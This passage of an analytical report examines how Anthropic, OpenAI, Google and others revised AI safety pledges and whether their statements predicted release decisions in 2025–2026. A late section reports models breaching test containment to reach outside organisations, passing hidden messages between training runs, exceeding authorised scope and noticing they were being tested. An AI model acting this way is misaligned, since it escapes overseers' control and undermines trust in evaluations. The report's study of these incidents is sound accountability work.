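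Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F, each in the areas they knew best. They judged companies against fixed standards instead of ranking them, but each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six area grades.

| Company | Overall, Winter 2025 | Overall, Summer 2026 | Safety frameworks, Summer 2026 |
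|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI scored 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and the institute still calls its grade a C+ in one sentence of the report. The institute also added two indicators since the previous edition, on safety incidents and military use, and one new expert joined the panel. Some companies' grades may have dropped because the test became harder.

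Critics have questioned who did the grading. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several panel members are prominent researchers and advocates who share the institute's worries about advanced AI. Each panel member's grades are confidential, so readers can't check whether the less worried experts graded differently. A worried panel would probably mark every company down, though, which would distort the grades more than the companies' ranking. Two of the indicators are harder to defend as measures of safety: whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it can be controlled, and whether it answered the institute's own survey.

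Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights, because those companies' customers choose the safety controls. The objection has some merit, since one indicator covers whether a developer stops people from removing a model's safeguards by further training, which is very difficult once anyone can download the weights. But Mistral also hadn't published a safety framework, which a company can do whether or not it publishes its weights. If anything, testing before release matters more for open models because the developer can't recall them.

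Most of the index measures the quality of companies' current practices and policies, so a low grade doesn't mean that a company broke a commitment. Its most relevant finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous.

### How Anthropic's pause pledge changed

In the first version of its policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay releases whenever its ability to build more capable models exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. It said it would manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter precautions at each higher level. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, Anthropic called the promise to pause or delay "perhaps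 the most notable aspect" of its policy.

Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic could substantially loosen its commitments only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic also wrote that catastrophic risks from other companies' models would not make such risks acceptable in its own, because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom".

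Anthropic rewrote much of the policy in October 2024 but retained its promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It added a footnote saying that it might lower the safeguards it required if another developer passed one of the danger thresholds without equivalent measures. It dropped the promise altogether in version 3.0 in February 2026. The main changes in these two revisions did not all go in the same direction.

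| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full testing at least every six months instead of every three | Frequent tests were crowding out thorough ones | Looser |
| October 2024 | Early signs of self-replication prompt more evaluation, not automatic safeguards | The abilities it had first considered did not need stronger safeguards | Looser |
| October 2024 | New danger threshold for models that speed up AI research | Progress could outpace its ability to assess risks | Stricter |
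| February 2026 | No general promise to pause | A company that paused alone could leave the world less safe | Looser |
| February 2026 | Regular public reports on the overall risk from its models | More transparency and accountability | Stricter |

Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations on its own. Its remaining promises to delay a model depend on what competitors do. If a competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to catch up, but not necessarily to delay its model.

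Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals went ahead, "has not yet arisen". In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher reports that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". She also quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design the original policy, as saying that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to those capabilities could have forced a ruinous slowdown. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

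The new policy makes it harder for Anthropic to use rivals as an excuse in private. If it goes ahead largely because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. The report must cover what Anthropic knows about competitors and how this affected its decision. Outsiders could check that this explanation exists, but under the 2023 policy they could have expected a pause.

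On the Future of Life Institute's website, Stuart Russell, a member of its panel, says companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". He is right that Anthropic no longer requires its model to be acceptably safe in absolute terms before release, but his description is harsher than Anthropic's text, which requires the company to explain whether the benefits justify the risks.

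Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. Version 3.2, from April, allowed the trust to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). This rule is stricter, but it covers how Anthropic reports on risk, not when it has to stop.

Anthropic also published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, says the framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding precautions to them. If so, the document California can enforce specifies less of what Anthropic will do than the voluntary one does.

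### Changes at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI wrote a similar exception into its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, six months after Anthropic's footnote. It reasoned that a rival releasing a high-risk model without comparable safeguards would raise the danger to the world and limit what OpenAI's own precautions could achieve. It also promised to announce any adjustment publicly and to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

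OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's 2026 change in one respect, because OpenAI's requirements stay in place until a rival releases something dangerous, whereas Anthropic gave up its general promise in anticipation of such a release. But one careless company could trigger OpenAI's clause, and OpenAI itself would decide whether relaxing its rules added much to the overall risk.

According to the Future of Life Institute, a reviewer found that Google DeepMind had "effectively voided" the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also retreated from its own. The main findings of the institute's index do not compare the old and new wording or give each company's reasons, so this is weaker evidence than Anthropic's published texts. Google DeepMind had strengthened other parts of its framework by adding coverage of manipulation, misalignment and internal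 use of its models, and Meta had done so by describing in more detail how its models might cause harm.

The four companies' changes were probably linked, because once one developer makes its caution depend on what its rivals do, the rivals have more reason to do the same. The reviewers saw this as a race to the bottom, but the companies could say it shows why they need common rules.

### Two ways to score a rewritten promise

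When a company has changed a promise, anyone checking whether the company kept it has to decide which version counts. They can use either the original version (original-text scoring) or the version in force when the company released the model (current-text scoring).

In 2023 Anthropic defined its second and third safety levels and promised to define tests for the fourth before training any third-level model, so that it would know where the next level of danger began before its models came close to it. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. By then its policy contained general thresholds for the fourth level, but not the detailed tests it had promised.

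Critics said that Anthropic had abandoned the promise. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that, since the October 2024 revision, the levels had referred to sets of safeguards instead of kinds of model. Anthropic had discussed dropping the promise in a marked-up copy of the policy on its website, but the main list of changes there did not mention it.

| Scoring rule | Version used | What Anthropic had to do | Verdict |
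|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | September 2023 | Define fourth-level tests before training a third-level model | Broken, if Claude Opus 4 was a third-level model |
| Current text | May 2025 | Rule out the need for fourth-level safeguards | Kept, on Anthropic's assessment |

Anthropic could dispute even the first verdict, since it called the safeguards a precaution and had not decided whether the model had definitely reached the third level. But under the 2023 policy, the tests were meant to give a warning somewhat before a model became dangerous, so its uncertainty would probably have counted against the company.

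Scoring a company against the original text of its policy helps show how far to trust its promises about the future. Someone who read the policy in 2023 and expected fourth-level tests to exist by the time of a model like this would have been wrong, whatever the policy said in 2025. Scoring the company against the current text shows whether it follows the rules it has now, which is closer to what a regulator enforcing SB 53 would ask.

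Scoring a company's promises by their current texts instead of the original ones can change its record a lot. Suppose a company makes ten promises, keeps six, breaks one, and replaces the other three before they apply with weaker versions that it keeps. Its record is 60% by the original texts and 90% by the current ones. A company could score 100% by the current texts if it weakened every promise it was about to break.

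The timing of a policy change is some guide to how suspicious to be of it. Anthropic changed the meaning of its levels seven months before it released Claude Opus 4, and narrowed its security requirements about a week before the release. The second change looks more like adjusting the rules to fit the product, but a company preparing both a model and a policy will often finish them at about the same time.

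### A pledge without an agreed text

Outsiders can't apply either rule if they don't know what a company promised. At the AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced a "landmark agreement" between governments and AI companies to test new models together before release. News reports named eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Critics later accused some of them of failing to give Britain's new AI Safety Institute the access they had promised.

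The government's press release was much vaguer than the accusation. It said governments and companies both had a crucial role in testing the next generation of models, before and after deployment, including by collaborating on tests for certain harmful capabilities. Nobody published an agreement setting out which models it covered, how early the institute would see them, or what kind of access the institute would get.

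Suppose a company let the institute use a finished model for three days just before its release, through the interface ordinary customers use. The company could fairly say it had worked with the government on testing before release. A critic could reply that three days was too short for the tests to affect anything. Another company might share no models but help the institute design its tests, and call that collaboration. The published wording doesn't establish whether either company kept its promise.

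The companies reportedly did not deny that there had been an agreement when journalists asked about it. They had probably agreed to something, perhaps only in conversation, but it is unclear what. Some of them may have violated the spirit of the agreement without breaking any specific obligation. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda allowing the American AI Safety Institute to test their models directly. Wang and colleagues could give those two companies a point for sharing information with government because the arrangement was in writing.

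### Whether revision is a form of learning

Companies have a reasonable case for changing their policies. Anthropic said in 2023 that its policy would change. At the time, nobody had built the more dangerous models that the policy was meant to control. A developer that never revised its policy would have kept its promise by running outdated tests that made no one safer. Some of Anthropic's changes look like lessons from experience, such as testing less often so that staff could test more thoroughly.

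Karnofsky's account suggests that removing the automatic consequence could also lead staff to test more honestly, because they have a reason not to find a dangerous capability if reporting one automatically stops the company's business. But the pressure would remain without the pledge, since a company that wants to sell a model would still prefer to report that it is safe. His account is also evidence that the pledge had some influence, because people would feel little pressure to avoid triggering a rule they expected to ignore.

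The main objection is that Anthropic dropped its pledge because of competition, which it had already considered in 2023, and not because it had learned something new about its models or safeguards. Gallagher reports that in July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that developers would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate safety commitments that cut into returns. Anthropic dropped its pledge 19 months later. A prediction deserves more weight than an explanation given afterwards, but this one would also have come true if the pledge had been a mistake from the start.

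GovAI notes that Anthropic's original policy included procedural commitments, such as appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer, that remained in the versions up to 2.2. Anthropic retained that officer in version 3.0 too, along with a process for staff to report violations. Fulfilling these promises is much less demanding than stopping work on a new model. If Anthropic had revised its policy purely in response to evidence about risk, there would be no particular reason for it to give up the most demanding promise.

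Anthropic could answer that the pause pledge was the promise that depended most on what other companies did. A company can appoint an officer by itself, but it can't keep the world safe by pausing alone. This is a serious argument for common rules, but a less convincing defence of the original pledge's record, because readers in 2023 could not have known that the promise would last only until competition made pausing too great a disadvantage.

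Gallagher and her colleagues doubt that companies should write the standards. She compares AI with accounting, where an independent board writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees the board, so that companies can't rewrite the standards their auditors apply. She also reports Dean Ball's opposing view that the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to specify good standards and that technologists should take the lead. An independent body of technologists might satisfy both Gallagher and Ball, but no such body yet exists for AI.

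Until one does, developers could make their own revisions easier to trust. A company could apply stricter rules immediately but looser ones only to models it had not yet started training. It could still correct its mistakes, but it could not drop a promise just because releasing a nearly finished model would break it. This would sometimes hold a company to a rule it had good reason to think was wrong. In those cases, it could ask an outside reviewer to approve an exception and publish the reasons before releasing the model.

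## Whether AI developers' safety statements predicted their release decisions

A developer can change its safety promises and still follow whichever version is in force, which may be all an outsider needs to forecast its next release. Anyone testing such forecasts could make a company look honest or hypocritical by selecting particular past releases, so it is best to set a rule for choosing them first.

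### Nine decisions from 2025 and 2026

This section covers companies' decisions to release, restrict or withhold one of their leading models between January 2025 and early December 2026. It includes a decision only if the company had already said something in public that implied an outcome outsiders could check. The verdict is a match if the company did what the statement implied, a mismatch if it did something else, and undetermined if the wording fits several outcomes or outsiders lack the facts. The verdicts use the wording in force at the time, which usually gives companies more favourable results than their original wording would.

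| Decision | Statement in force | What it implied | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | It will report on every significant public release | A safety report with the model | A model card three weeks later | Mismatch |
| Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Third-level safeguards unless it can rule out the need | The safeguards, or a delay | Release with the safeguards | Match |
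| xAI releases Grok 4, July 2025 | It will be open about how it applies its safety framework | Some account of its tests | No system card for six weeks | Undetermined |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview, then releases a public version, April to June 2026 | Wider access needs safeguards that block the most dangerous outputs | No public version without them | Public version with new safeguards | Match |
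| OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Development of a Critical model halts until adequate safeguards exist | A stop, then a well-protected release | Partial pauses, then a restricted release | Undetermined |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | No deployment if the remaining risk is unacceptable | Withholding if tests go badly | Withheld | Match |
| Google releases Gemini 4 models, October to November 2026 | Safeguards must bring risk to an appropriate level | No release before then | Four models in about five weeks | Undetermined |
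| Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | AI companies must slow down | Some restraint | Better models, with one ability held back | Undetermined |
| Anthropic pauses releases and delays training, November 2026 | AI companies must slow down | Some restraint | Both delayed | Match |

These are only the best-known decisions that fit the rule. Including the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex would add another undetermined verdict. OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying that it wasn't a frontier model. The rule covers only leading models, so it excludes that release, which favours OpenAI. It also misses any model that a company quietly held back.

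### Two late reports in 2025

In the White House commitments of 2023, Google promised to publish reports on all significant new models it released to the public, including the results of safety tests. It opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a model card (a short system card) until 16 April. Google said that the release was experimental and that documentation would follow when the model became generally available. But the commitment made no exception for experimental releases, and people were already using the model, so this was a mismatch, though a fairly mild one.

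xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published no system card until 20 August, so its users waited about twice as long as Google's. But xAI had promised less. It had not signed the White House commitments, and the Seoul commitments, which it had signed, ask for public transparency without saying when or in what form. Its safety framework was still a draft, which it had said in February it would update within three months.

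Scoring companies against their own statements favours those that promise little. But a forecaster who took xAI's vagueness as a sign that the company would publish little about Grok 4 would have been right.

### Safeguards for Claude Opus 4 and Mythos

The release of Claude Opus 4 is the clearest example from 2025 of a developer following its stated safety policy. When Anthropic couldn't rule out the biological risk, it applied the stricter safeguards its policy required, including filters on dangerous questions and better protection for the model's weights. It could have interpreted ambiguous test results in a way that avoided these requirements. But the safeguards were ready when the model was, after Anthropic narrowed the security requirements shortly before release, so the company didn't have to choose between following its policy and launching on time.

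In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave it only to selected organisations that would use it for defence. Two months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its general promise to pause, so an outsider who relied on the policy would have expected an ordinary release. Anthropic said it hoped to offer models of this class more widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. In June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and kept Claude Mythos 5, the same model without those safeguards, for vetted organisations.

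Anthropic kept its word about the public version, but the limited release in April could have had reasons other than caution. A large model is expensive to run for millions of customers, and saying publicly that a model is too dangerous to sell is also good advertising for it.

Government pressure can also determine whether a model is available. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that earlier Fable and Mythos models were withdrawn because of government directives, so a Claude model's absence doesn't necessarily reflect Anthropic's own judgement. In the other direction, *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (The National, 2026) reports that the White House demanded that Anthropic remove some restrictions on military use of its models, and that the two are still in a legal battle over this.

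### OpenAI's two decisions on Astra

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the company to halt development of a model that reached the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Reuters reported that on 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level in cyber capability, and paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) also describes a two-week pause in some of OpenAI's training and a longer hold, until 28 August, on its largest planned training run. OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities.

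OpenAI began releasing its first Critical model 27 days after its warning. It paused some work and restricted access. Someone who read the framework in 2025 would probably have expected a longer stop, but the framework never said that a Critical model must remain unreleased. Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how much work it had to stop and whether the safeguards were adequate, and OpenAI decided both of these itself.

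OpenAI could have avoided the question by rating Astra one level lower. It didn't, which is some evidence that it takes its thresholds seriously, although customers could also learn from the rating that no earlier OpenAI model was as capable at cybersecurity.

News broke on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' summary of a Wall Street Journal report. KTVU adds that OpenAI's own researchers had voiced concerns. The decision fits OpenAI's promise not to deploy a model with unacceptable risk, and OpenAI gave up a planned product to keep that promise. However, OpenAI already had Astra to sell, which made the sacrifice smaller. It was also under official scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack, and another incident would have been very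 damaging.

Within a month, OpenAI released a model it considered extremely capable of cyberattacks and withheld that model's successor, although the same vague promise covered both. It may have treated them differently because they posed different kinds of danger. A company can refuse customers' requests for help with hacking, but that does little to stop a model from exceeding its instructions on an innocent task. If OpenAI reasons this way, a forecaster should pay more attention to misbehaviour in testing than to the capability rating.

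### Google's Gemini 4 models

Google announced the first Gemini 4 model, Argon, on 30 September and restricted access at first, according to Business Today. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Freedom Bunker is a partisan site and a weak source for this, and the number of releases doesn't measure how much more capable each model was.

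The releases didn't clearly break any commitment Google had made, though they look inconsistent with what its leaders had been saying. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was among those who supported Amodei's September call for a slowdown. But supporting a slowdown for everyone doesn't commit a company to slowing down alone. Google's framework also sets no clear limit on how many models it can release, because it requires only an appropriate level of risk.

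### Anthropic's releases after its call to slow down

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that Anthropic had "tried to prioritize caution over speed" and that AI developers must now improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Of his three proposals, Anthropic undertook only one on its own, which was to give outside evaluators the access its employees have. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk expected research to continue at the same speed, but thought companies could keep new capabilities from the public. If he is right, the time between public releases would be weak evidence of how fast a company is improving its models.

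Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The Indian Express' *Anthropic unveils Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 ahead of potential IPO* calls the November models Anthropic's first frontier release since the essay, which is true only if Opus 5.5 doesn't count as a frontier model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the new models are better at coding and reasoning than the previous versions and up to 30% faster. Anthropic also cut the price by a fifth. Four days before the November release, METR published its finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as in 2025.

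Anthropic also showed some restraint. It deliberately limited the new models' training in certain research skills that could directly speed up AI development, leaving those skills at about the level of Opus 5.5, according to Mynavi News' *「Claude Fable 5.2」「Mythos 5.2」発表 性能と速度を向上、API料金は20％引き下げ* (2026). The skills relate closely to one of Amodei's main worries in September, when he warned about AI helping to build its successors. Anthropic released the models even though, as it disclosed, they remarked more often than earlier ones that they might be in a test, which makes it harder to know how they behave outside tests.

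On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, which announced several separate changes Anthropic had made. Some news reports described them as a single six-week pause.

| Activity | What Anthropic did | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Paused it, pushing back some launches | Until its misuse classifiers improve |
| Internal use of one frontier model | Delayed full use during further testing | Not stated |
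| Pretraining of the next model | Moved the start from November to January | At least six weeks |
| Use of each newly trained frontier model to improve its successors | Added a waiting period, with safety work exempt | 14 days, as an experiment |
| Smaller-scale research | Continued it | No interruption |

*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests or answers, were not yet good enough for more capable models. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had reported that Fable 5.2 was as well protected as its predecessor while blocking far fewer requests. Both statements can be true if the next models need much better protection, but customers who read the November announcement would not have expected the pause.

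Someone who had read Anthropic's safety policy would not have expected the delay either, because the policy's remaining promises to delay a model depend largely on what competitors do. According to *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic had recently decided to require a higher standard before training its next generation, and delayed training because it did not meet that standard. The company's general claim to be cautious was a better guide to this decision than its detailed rules. But that claim was also compatible with the release on 9 November, so an outsider could not have used it to predict whether Anthropic would delay or release.

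Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of a model while it strengthened monitoring, but this restraint was narrower. Staff could still use existing models to build new ones, and the wait was 14 days, compared with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. Still, a company interested only in appearances would have had little reason to restrict internal use.

### How costly the pause was

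The pause is better evidence of Anthropic's priorities if it set the company back against its competitors. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic had never published its training schedule, so outsiders can't confirm that training would otherwise have started in November.

Moving staff may be a bigger sacrifice for Anthropic than the delay. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. Scripps News says Anthropic was also using the time to set up computing systems that would better protect its weights from theft. This work could have required a pause anyway, and it also serves Anthropic's commercial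 interests.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9%, to $106.45, on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company was worth around $1.3 trillion, so the rise added roughly $200 billion to its value. The announcement may not have been the only cause, because there were also rumours, which Anthropic had not confirmed, that it had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Investors may also have thought that a delay now would prevent a more expensive accident or lawsuit later. Whatever the reason, the delay doesn't look like much of a sacrifice when the company's owners became richer that day. Future announcements of this kind will be less informative if careless companies expect the same reward.

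Publicity is another possible motive. Alberto notes that some people had read even the September essay as marketing for Anthropic's stock-market listing. The pause became public eleven days after trading began, so it can't have helped to sell the new shares. It did support the essay's main purpose, which was to propose legislation, because a company asking Congress to slow everybody down is more persuasive if it has already slowed down itself, whether or not it expects to gain from the law. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists mandatory testing and limits on AI that improves itself among the proposals.

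### The critics' statement and Anthropic's answer

On 18 November, the day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, and others published the MisAnthropic Statement, which declared that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Its signatories included Nobel laureates, Turing Award winners, and both people who want AI development to speed up and people who want it to slow down. According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the centre accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as an advantage, dropping its promise to pause unilaterally, and lobbying to weaken safety bills. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* reports that the statement later passed 1,000 signatures.

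The charge about investors is the most relevant to forecasting because it concerns two descriptions of the same practice. Amodei has publicly called for limits on AI that builds its successors. In its share filing, Anthropic described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude can help build the next, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*. METR's researchers attributed much of Anthropic's faster progress to help from AI, which the filing would lead readers to expect. Of the two descriptions, the filing's is also the one investors could sue over if it were false.

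Some signatories had interests of their own, including a co-founder of xAI. The statement contains opinions about Anthropic's policies and motives, not tests of its models. Anthropic did not immediately respond when The National asked for comment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published twelve days later, Amodei (2026) addresses the general accusation. He denies that Anthropic's strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and argues that its record justifies the approach.

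Anthropic has sometimes made sacrifices, but its record can't settle whether critics are right that it speeds up the whole industry by competing at the front. A company can do that while treating each of its own models carefully. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi's response from 2 December, credits Anthropic with sometimes doing the right thing when that required sacrifice. It adds that at other times Anthropic has not, and that some of its choices were forced on it in ways outsiders can't easily see.

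### Models that escaped during tests

In the summer of 2026, developers' claims about testing were more clearly wrong than their claims about releases. OpenAI had assured the public that its oversight was constant. Testing a model's hacking skills makes sense only if the developer believes the model can't reach real targets, but KTVU lists disclosures by four companies whose models did reach them.

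| Company | Disclosed | Unauthorised access | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21 July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face had detected the intrusion a week earlier |
| Anthropic | 30 July | Three organisations | Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs |
| Meta | 5 August | One company | Meta reported a faulty set-up in tests by an outside firm |
| Google | 18 September | Three companies, in May | Google disclosed it after a newspaper's inquiry |

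The failures may have been rare per test. Anthropic found one affected organisation for about every 47,000 runs it reviewed. But a developer that runs hundreds of thousands of tests needs a failure rate far below what a person could detect by checking a few dozen.

These incidents weaken the case that self-descriptions distinguish careful developers. Anthropic and OpenAI describe their safety practices more fully than Meta does, but their models also escaped. xAI is missing from the table, which could mean that its models stayed contained or that nobody checked. The companies differed more in how they disclosed the incidents. Anthropic searched its own records, although only after OpenAI's announcement prompted it to, while Google's case took about four months to become public. Strong safety language may predict candour better than competence, but four cases are too few to be confident of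 that.

OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in September, according to Asianet Newsable, the earliest from the previous October. In one, models used an internal software store to exchange messages between training runs that should have been separate. OpenAI blamed weak security controls and models that had improved faster than it expected. If that is accurate, the company meant its rules seriously but overestimated its control. It then promised to disclose straightforward incidents within six business days, and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Outsiders will be able to check the twelve-day deadline only if OpenAI also publishes the date each incident was reported.

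Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, report that Anthropic had said it wouldn't need to pause if it followed its safety guardrails, but later paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions. Anthropic's statement was too optimistic about the guardrails, and a forecaster who believed it would have expected less caution than the company showed.

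### Whether stronger claims went with more restraint

Comparing firms gives weak evidence that safety statements predicted release decisions. Anthropic makes the strongest claims about its own caution, and it restricted or delayed its models most often. OpenAI ranks second on both measures, Google third and xAI last. If the two rankings were unrelated, the chance that they would be identical would be 1 in 24. But anyone who ranks the firms already knows what they did, which makes matching rankings more likely than that.

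The pattern also has other explanations. Anthropic and OpenAI had some of the most capable models in 2026, so they had more risk to contain. Both were under intense public scrutiny by the autumn. A company that advertises its caution also has a reason to present every delay as a safety measure, while a rival might call the same delay an ordinary schedule change.

Within Anthropic, the relationship was the reverse, with more announced restraint after a safety promise ended than while it was in force. Anthropic had a general promise to pause from September 2023 to February 2026, but in that time it announced no pause comparable to the one in November. After dropping the promise, it restricted Mythos Preview in April, paused some training in the summer and stopped new general releases in the autumn. The promise had applied only when safeguards were inadequate, so Anthropic may have kept it throughout,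 but its removal did not predict less restraint. More powerful models and a series of public failures seem to have mattered more than the text of the policy.

The tally of nine decisions is also weak evidence. It has four matches, one mismatch and four undetermined verdicts. If the five clear cases were a random sample, the true rate of matches could plausibly be anywhere between 28% and 99%. They are not a random sample, since Anthropic made three of the five decisions. A different judge could also reasonably change several verdicts. Depending on how the undetermined cases turned out, the companies would have matched their statements in 44% to 89% of the nine decisions.

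Even if developers' release decisions usually matched their safety statements, that would not show that the statements helped predict the decisions. Every large developer has promised something about safety, so there are none without such promises to compare them with.

### A forecast to register before the next releases

A better test would record the forecasts before the decisions. Anthropic already does something similar with its safety goals. On 19 February, it set a goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to find them (*Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, 2026). The deadline was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic stated moderate confidence that it would succeed. It reported success in October, based on its own assessment.

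Outsiders could register a similar forecast by 31 December 2026 for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. It would cover the first model that each company makes generally available between 1 January and 30 June 2027 and describes as its most capable. They would predict whether, by the end of the release day, the company will have published a system card with a result for every danger listed for assessment in its safety framework. The organisers would save copies of the frameworks in advance so that later changes couldn't affect the result, and two people would judge each case separately. A company that released no such model would be excluded.

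One forecaster would see only the companies' published statements. A second would give every company the same probability, and a third would see only how each company had handled its previous releases. The table gives invented forecasts for the first two.

| Company | Forecast from statements | Same forecast for all | Suppose it publishes in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | 60% | Yes |
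| OpenAI | 80% | 60% | Yes |
| Google | 60% | 60% | Yes |
| Meta | 40% | 60% | No |
| xAI | 30% | 60% | No |

The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. The forecaster who read the statements would score 0.09 here and the one who treated all companies alike would score 0.24, so the statements would have helped. Confident forecasts that turn out wrong raise the score sharply. If Anthropic had failed to publish in time, the 90% forecast alone would have raised the first forecaster's average by 0.16.

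If the forecaster who saw only past conduct did just as well, the statements would have added no predictive value beyond the companies' records. One round would not prove much, because if three of the five companies published in time, a random ranking would still put those three at the top one time in ten. The exercise would need to be repeated over several releases, and even then it would cover the same five companies.

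Publishing a system card is much easier than withholding a model, so the forecasters should also answer a conditional question: if a company rates a new model at its highest danger level, will it keep the model's most dangerous abilities from the general public for at least 30 days? The organisers would score this question only for companies that report such a model. They should also record whether the company's staff could use the model during that time, since Musk's suggestion of withholding models from the public would not restrict internal use.

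Anthropic's pause allows some quicker tests. Exame (2026) reports that the company's public roadmap sets deadlines of 15 December for a policy proposal on outside evaluators and 15 January for one on controlling the pace of development. A forecaster could also predict whether Anthropic will explain how it has improved its misuse classifiers before it releases another frontier model to the public. If it releases one without an explanation, outsiders could not tell whether it had met its own condition for ending the pause.

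Outsiders will find it harder to check whether pretraining waits until January. Six METR staff have been working inside Anthropic with broad access, though not to customers' data, legally privileged material or some details of how the models are built. Anthropic has no general veto over the analyses METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove certain kinds of confidential information. A forecast about the training date would therefore need Anthropic to agree, before January, that METR may publish the date training began.
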